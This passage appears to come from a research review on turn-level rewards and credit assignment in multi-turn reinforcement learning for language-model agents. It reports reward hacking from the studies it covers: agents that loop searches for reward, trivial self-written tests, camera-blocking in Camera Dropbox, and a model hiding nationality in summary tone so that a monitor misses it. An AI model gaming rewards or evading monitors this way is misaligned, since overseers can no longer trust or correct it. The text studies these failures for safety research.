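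A smaller description of the state, such as the current files and test results, could restore the guarantee if nothing else affected later turns. But this condition fails for models that make more errors when their context contains their earlier mistakes, because two runs with the same files and test results can then continue differently.

Collecting new runs during training is a more promising way around the coverage problem. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can learn this way from outcome labels. The number of runs it needs grows as $H^3$ and also depends on how well the best possible dataset could cover all the policies under consideration. This guarantee is within about a factor of $H$ of the guarantee for a standard method that is given the reward for every turn.

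Chen and colleagues' algorithm chooses the reward function and the value function together, favouring optimistic combinations that fit the data. They show that the simpler approach of fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail, because the agent may never visit the states that would expose the model's errors. In the worst case, no amount of data is enough. Developers who train a reward model once and then optimise against it take a similar risk.

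Outcome labels can also require exponentially more runs than turn-level rewards for a reason unrelated to long horizons. Chen and colleagues construct two-turn problems in which each turn's reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. The number of runs needed grows roughly as $d^2$ with turn-level rewards, but exponentially with $d$ when only the total reward is available.

### Goals that are not sums

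In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie calculate more exactly how much extra data a learner needs when each run has only one label. Each turn can earn up to 1, and the learner must get within a fixed distance of the best policy. With outcome labels, the number of stored runs it needs grows as $H^4$, and no method can do better. With turn-level labels, the best known lower limit they cite grows as $H^3$. The extra factor of $H$ appears even in a task with a fixed sequence of states and two actions per turn, so it comes only from compressing $H$ rewards into one number.

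For a 100-turn task, outcome labels could therefore require about 100 times as many runs, ignoring constant factors. But each run needs only one outcome label, compared with 100 turn-level labels, so as tasks get longer, the total number of labels grows at least as fast with turn-level labels as with outcome labels. Turn-level labels reduce the number of runs, but they save money only if a run costs more than the labels on it.

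The comparison changes when the goal is for every turn to succeed. For example, if a combination lock has 20 digits, each 0 or 1, an old policy that guesses opens it about once in a million runs. Every other run gets the same label, "failed". If each digit had its own label, one run would reveal the whole combination, because if a digit is wrong, the other value is right.

Ren and Xie prove that for such goals, a learner that sees only final outcomes may need more than $2^{H-2}$ runs to bring its expected loss below one eighth. That is about 262,000 runs for 20 turns and 281 trillion for 50. This holds even when the environment has no randomness and the old policy gives each of the best policy's actions at least half the probability that the best policy does.

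All-or-nothing labels are a severe obstacle when the old policy almost never succeeds, but a much smaller one when it sometimes does. For example, if it gets each turn right 95% of the time, independently of the other turns, about one 50-turn run in 13 succeeds, and the agent can learn what to do from those runs.

Ren and Xie also identify goals between these extremes that a learner can handle with a number of runs polynomial in $H$. One condition is that differences in turn rewards remain visible in the final label that combines them. In the lock, by contrast, two combinations that differ in one digit produce different labels on only two of the million possible sequences. The other condition is that these differences also survive the turn-by-turn calculation of values during training. The theory assumes that the learner knows how turn rewards combine into an outcome, which is unrealistic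 for much open-ended work.

### How far back does a final result reach?

A final result usually contains less information about early turns than about late ones. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, calculates how quickly the information fades, with applications to factory inspection as well as AI reasoning. The calculation compares two possibilities for turn $t$, such as a sound step and a flawed one, while the later turns work the same way in both cases. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how much the two possibilities differ in the states they lead to just after turn $t$. Each later turn preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of that difference, because sound work can go wrong and flawed work can get repaired. To tell the two possibilities apart from final results, with error probabilities that add up to at most $\alpha$, one needs at least

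$$n \ge \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

results.

Suppose a program is either sound or flawed, and each turn switches it from one to the other with probability 5%. Then $\eta=(1-2\times0.05)^2=0.81$. Judging a turn 20 steps before the end takes about 68 times as many results as judging the last turn, and a turn 50 steps before the end takes nearly 38,000 times as many.

Turning the formula around gives the critical horizon, the number of turns before the end that $n$ results can reach:

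$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)} .$$

With a million results and $\Delta^2=0.1$, the critical horizon is about 110 turns if $\eta=0.9$ but only 32 if $\eta=0.7$. Doubling the number of results at $\eta=0.9$ adds fewer than seven turns.

This limit matters less when only the final result counts. If an early flaw barely changes the final results, it barely lowers the success rate. With $\eta=0.9$ and the same $\Delta^2$ for every turn, flaws in all the turns more than 110 from the end could together lower the success rate by only about one percentage point. The limit is more serious when the final check misses part of the harm. If an agent weakens access controls on turn 5, the tests on turn 150 may still pass, and more test results won't reveal the problem.

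### How often to inspect

Inspecting a run partway through shortens the distance that information has to travel. If $\eta$ is the same on every turn, Emadi proves that evenly spaced inspections minimise the number of runs needed to judge the hardest turn. A 200-turn task with a critical horizon of 32 turns needs at least six inspections, or about one every 29 turns. In a simulation with 20 steps and three inspections, even spacing gave a worst-case error 40% to 47% lower than the alternatives. Inspections should be closer together where turns lose information faster.

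The number of inspections must grow at least in proportion to $H/\ln H$ to keep the amount of data polynomial in $H$. So even when outcome labels aren't enough, developers may not need to label every turn, but they can't rely on a fixed number of checkpoints as tasks get longer.

Repeating the rest of a run from the same point also provides more information, but Emadi argues that this has limited value because the repeated runs share the same earlier mistakes. If their results have a correlation of $\rho$, no number of repetitions gives more information than $1/\rho$ independent runs. In a test on school mathematics problems, $\rho$ was about 0.49, and the benefit levelled off at the equivalent of 2.2 independent runs. This cap applies to averages over many starting points, but not to estimates of one state's value from independent continuations of its exact history, so restarting remains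 a sound way to estimate advantages.

Emadi explains the apparent contradiction between the exponential limit and the polynomial result by Jia and colleagues by arguing that the coverage ratio itself grows exponentially in deep processes. Emadi also asks a different question, whether a given turn was flawed, while Jia and colleagues ask which policy earns the most reward. A reward model that credits the wrong turns can still be used to identify that policy.

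*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, gives a smaller gap for learning to check chains of reasoning. It finds that outcome supervision needs more labelled examples by a factor proportional to $n/\ln n$ for a chain of $n$ steps, and measures a factor of 6.7 for 20-step chains. It reconciles this with Jia and colleagues' result by noting that they count trajectories under a coverage condition, not labelled examples.

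A faulty step is easier to find in a chain of reasoning than in an agent's run. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that judging a mathematical answer typically requires checking each step of the derivation, whereas an agent may fail because it never took a necessary action, gathered too little evidence or explored without making progress. A rater looking for an incorrect turn in such a run may find none. A label that measures each turn's long-run effect on the outcome could still assign the loss to a particular turn, such as the one on which the agent submitted its work without running the tests.

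## What has turn-level reward done in training?

Turn-level scores enter reinforcement learning through the advantage of each action. With $A_t$ for the estimated advantage on turn $t$, training moves the policy in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} A_t\,\nabla\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

so actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. Turn-level scores let the advantages differ within a run, unlike the single final score in K2-Horizon.

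Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, describe one way to do this. Their method samples several actions from the same state and compares their scores to get a local advantage $A^I_t$. It then adds the local advantages of later turns and the advantage $A^O$ of the final result, with a discount $\alpha$ for each turn of delay:

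$$A_t=\sum_{l=t}^{H-1}\alpha^{l-t}A^I_l+\alpha^{H-t}A^O .$$

In the leap-year example, suppose the wrong edit on turn 3 has a local advantage of −1, the repair on turn 5 has +1, the other turns have 0, and $A^O=0.5$. With $\alpha=1$, the wrong edit gets +0.5, so training encourages it, because it also gets credit for the repair that it made necessary. With $\alpha=0.5$, the wrong edit gets −0.72, so training discourages it, and the repair gets +1.13.

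Sampling several actions at every turn quickly becomes impractical. With eight samples per turn, a ten-turn task needs $8^9$, or about 134 million, trajectories. For longer tasks, Wei and colleagues use PPO, an algorithm that trains a second network to predict the remaining reward. PPO needs only one trajectory at a time. A turn's advantage depends on how far the rewards that follow exceed the prediction.

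Turn-level scores can come from a program that checks whether a command ran, or from a language model that judges the turn. Developers can also continue the task several times from the same point and average the results, or train a model to infer from final results which turns helped.

### Gains on short tasks

Wei and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia once and then answer a question. The model gave the exact answer 50% of the time when each turn had its own advantage, and 33% when training merged the same kinds of reward into one score for the whole episode. Merging doesn't change which policy earns the most reward, so the gain came from assigning credit more precisely. With only a final reward, the model never got the answer right, but it also stopped using the search tool successfully, so that result mainly reflects a breakdown in training.

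The gain was much smaller on searches of up to four turns, where a 120-billion-parameter model judged each turn. Average accuracy over seven question-answering datasets was 43.2% with only a final reward and 44.7% with turn scores. Several methods collapsed during training, and Wei and colleagues used the last stable version of each for the comparison. The benefit of more stable training may therefore be larger than the 1.5-point gain.

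Turn scores hurt performance when training treated each turn as a separate example. Models trained this way averaged only 29.3% accuracy and often earned high turn scores while failing the task. They had learned to do well on individual turns without coordinating them.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, avoid the need for turn labels altogether. Their method, iStar, trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ on pairs of better and worse runs, and scores each action by how much more likely this model finds it than the recent policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ did:

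$$r_\phi(s_t,a_t)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

The pairs come from the policy's latest runs, so the scoring model keeps learning from states that the policy reaches. Training then adds each action's standardised score to the advantage of the whole run.

On WebShop, a simulated online shop, iStar reached a success rate of 86.5%, compared with 77.4% for the same algorithm using only final results. On a visual version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the rates were 91.7% and 86.3%. Sokoban is a good test of turn-level credit because the player can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

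GiGPO, another method that assigns credit to turns, compares the outcomes of different actions taken from the same state. It reached 84.1% on WebShop, which differs from iStar's result by less than the variation between training runs. iStar's lead was clearer on Sokoban, at 5.8 points. iStar can also handle open-ended conversation, where the same state rarely occurs twice. In the hard scenarios of SOTOPIA, a simulation of social situations, it raised the average rating for achieving a goal from 6.68 to 7.16 out of 10 when GPT-4o played the other person.

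How training combines the turn scores with the final reward also matters. In a single-run comparison on WebShop, Liu and colleagues got 81.3% by adding the two before computing advantages, and 89.1% by computing an advantage for each separately. iStar learns its turn scores from which runs the final judge preferred, so if that judge rewards confident but false claims, the scores will probably be higher for turns that contain them.

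### Rewards for searching forever

Scores from simple programs can be correct and still train useless behaviour. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter software agent with a limit of 15 turns. On each turn, the agent could receive 0.1 for the right format, 0.1 for a command that ran and up to 0.2 for its choice of tool. At the end, it received 10 for a working patch, 0 for a faulty one, −1 for submitting without changing any code and −2 for never submitting.

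Their remedy, gating, cancels the turn rewards if the agent changes nothing or never submits. The table shows what different runs would earn if every turn received the full 0.4 and the rewards were simply added.

| Agent's behaviour | Without gating | With gating |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for 15 turns and never submits | 4 | −2 |
| Submits no changes on turn 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Submits a faulty patch on turn 5 | 2 | 2 |
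| Submits a faulty patch on turn 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Submits a working patch on turn 5 | 12 | 12 |

A working patch earns the most reward, but the agent's success rate was only 0.2% when training began, so it almost never received that reward. Without gating, it could reliably earn more by searching until time ran out than by submitting a faulty patch early. Over 100 training steps, the share of runs in which it submitted anything fell from 47.6% to 1.4%, while its total reward kept rising. In some runs it repeated the search command "grep" until it reached the turn limit.

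A longer turn limit would make the problem worse. Over 50 turns, an agent that only searched would earn $50\times0.4-2=18$, more than the 14 for a working patch on turn 10. The reward for searching grows in proportion to the horizon while the reward for fixing the bug stays the same, so with a long enough limit even an agent that can fix the bug earns more by only searching.

With gating, the agent submitted in 93.8% of runs after 75 training steps, although this fell to 80.6% after 100. But it had changed the code in only 22.4% of runs at its peak, and it still solved only 0.2% of tasks. Gating prevented the collapse without teaching the agent to fix bugs. It also left an incentive to delay, since a faulty patch earns three times as much reward on turn 15 as on turn 5.

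Gating can also be too strict. When Sun and colleagues gave the turn rewards only for solved tasks, the submission rate improved more slowly because the agent seldom received any.

The search loop has been compared to the "echo trap" described in RAGEN, a 2025 study of multi-turn training, in which a policy settles into reasoning patterns that earn reward locally. The search loop is easier to explain because the reward rule itself rewards repetition.

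Turn rewards can also make an agent stop too soon. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), an agent rewarded for concise work learned to explore too little on tasks that needed a chain of tool calls. The fix was to reward thoroughness on those tasks and brevity only where it did no harm.

### Rewards that cancel

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, avoids the search loop by paying for progress instead of activity. If $\Phi(s)$ estimates how far along the task is, the addition to each turn's reward is

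$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. If $\gamma=1$ and $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every run, the additions sum to $-\Phi(s_1)$ whatever the agent does, so they can't change which policy is best.

Suppose each turn's reward is the change in $\Phi$, the share of relevant tests that the code passes. Repeating a search leaves $\Phi$ unchanged and earns nothing. Breaking a test and then repairing it brings a loss and an equal gain, so the agent can't accumulate reward by repeating the cycle. An agent that gets most of the tests to pass receives credit early, but the final turn subtracts the same amount, leaving only the ordinary reward for the result.

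This protection depends on training with the sum of the shaped rewards over the rest of the run, so it doesn't automatically extend to a method such as iStar, which standardises the turn scores and gives each action only the score for its own turn. Shaping also preserves the faults of the final reward. If the final tests accept a program that returns stored answers, writing such a program can remain the best policy, and the extra feedback may help the agent find it sooner.

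### Optimising one turn at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address faulty final rewards by changing what training optimises. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". On each turn, the agent learns to maximise only

$$r^I(s_t,a_t)+r^A(s_t,a_t),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent gets no credit on this turn for rewards on later turns. Any planning has to come from the overseer's judgement.

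The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an undesired strategy needs at least two steps to earn a high reward. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered.

Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9 on the first turn, and the code then earns 0.5 with the thorough tests and 1.0 with the trivial ones. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because their total reward is 1.9, compared with 1.4 for thorough tests. MONA doesn't favour them, because it uses only the first turn's reward to compare the tests, and that is 0.9 for both.

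Over ten training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct but very simple tests, often with the same expected output for every test. The code passed these tests but did badly on hidden, high-quality ones. MONA earned a lower training reward but did better on the hidden tests, although both methods used the same reward for each step.

In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

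With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's, then rejected applications with more negative summaries. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced its accuracy, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The monitor flagged almost nothing. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and its accuracy was close to the best possible without that information.

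Both language-model tasks had only two steps. To test longer runs, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a small grid world in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box falling in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, using the original researchers' released data, that ordinary training led to this behaviour in 91.5% of runs. With MONA, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, and it completed the task as intended in 99.9% of runs.

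### Why the overseer should not wait for the outcome

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not its later ones. The agent therefore still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current action. The proof covers only the incentives this training creates, so a model could have learned elsewhere to pursue multi-step hacks.

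Preference training on single replies also ignores later rewards, but MONA adds an overseer's forecast of where the action is likely to lead.

One way to improve that forecast is to finish the task and observe the result, as AggreVaTe does with an expert. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and using the resulting reward as approval for the summary. Reward hacking returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model.

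Scoring a turn by running the task to completion gives a good estimate of the action's value under the final reward, but the estimate includes any fault in that reward. An overseer's forecast can avoid the fault only because it leaves out the actual outcome, which also makes it less accurate. Completed runs are therefore a good source of turn scores when the final check is reliable, but are risky otherwise.

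MONA also prevents the agent from discovering good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but proved brilliant, and which an overseer would probably have disapproved of. They thought this drawback outweighed MONA's benefits for the systems of early 2025, because people could usually still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

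MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code on the second turn that simply returned the expected test answers. Smaller steps help if the overseer can judge them more reliably, but they also require more judgements.

As a compromise, training can count rewards for a few turns ahead. In Camera Dropbox, looking further ahead generally improved performance but also made the agent more likely to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the overseer's forecasts, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task. Even with heavy noise, some settings produced good results without hacking.

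Heath replaced the perfect forecasts with learned ones, which are closer to what developers would have in practice. One model predicted whether an action belonged to intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to hacking, and the reward was the difference between the two predictions. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera to score twice, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so it had probably not trained long enough to learn either behaviour. The result is therefore little evidence about whether learned approval stays safe under strong optimisation.

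### Turn scores and longer runs

If turn-level feedback prevents losses from building up, it should help more as tasks get longer. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this prediction, by varying how many turns an agent may take.

Training on final results alone taught a 4-billion-parameter model to recover from errors but did not improve its ordinary turns. From the same states, the trained model chose a better action than the original model in only 42.8% of cases on FrozenLake, a navigation game, and 46.8% on a programming task. When researchers inserted a wrong action, the trained model did better in about two thirds of cases on both tasks. On FrozenLake, it then succeeded 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the original.

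This helps when there is enough time to recover. The full limit on FrozenLake was 70 turns. In the next table, success means that at least one of eight attempts succeeded. "Turn-level credit" is GiGPO, and "mixed limits" is training that used only the final result but varied the turn limit.

| Training | 4B, quarter limit | 4B, full limit | 8B, quarter limit | 8B, full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
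| None | 30.3% | 61.6% | 34.0% | 58.5% |
| Final result only | 28.7% | 72.4% | 31.9% | 78.0% |
| Turn-level credit | 38.4% | 76.5% | 34.6% | 71.5% |
| Final result, mixed limits | 37.6% | 73.5% | 40.8% | 79.6% |

For the smaller model, turn-level credit helped most under the tight limit, where mistakes are hardest to repair. For the larger model, it helped a little under the tight limit and hurt under the full limit. Training with mixed limits, which doesn't score turns, matched or nearly matched turn-level credit under the tight limit for the smaller model and beat it for the larger model. On a tool-use benchmark with no exact way to score turns, GiGPO beat training on final results by only about one point for the smaller model under either limit.

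Zhu and colleagues also trained on the exact value of each FrozenLake action, which a program can compute because the game is small. This made success much steadier across turn limits. The result supports the idea that accurate turn scores help, but such scores can be computed for few real tasks.

A larger turn limit, though, gives the agent more time for the same task rather than a longer task, so success should rise with the limit even if the later turns are less reliable. Zhu and colleagues also measured success on tasks with a reliable final check, so their results can't show whether an agent departs from what its developers intended.

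The MONA experiments measure departures from the intended goal, using hidden tests and altered nationalities, but only over two steps for language models. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues varied how far ahead rewards counted in training but kept the task the same. None of these experiments therefore shows that turn-level feedback keeps the departure steady as the horizon grows. Extending MONA's programming task to 5, 10 and 20 rounds of tests and code, with hidden tests after every round, would measure directly whether it does.
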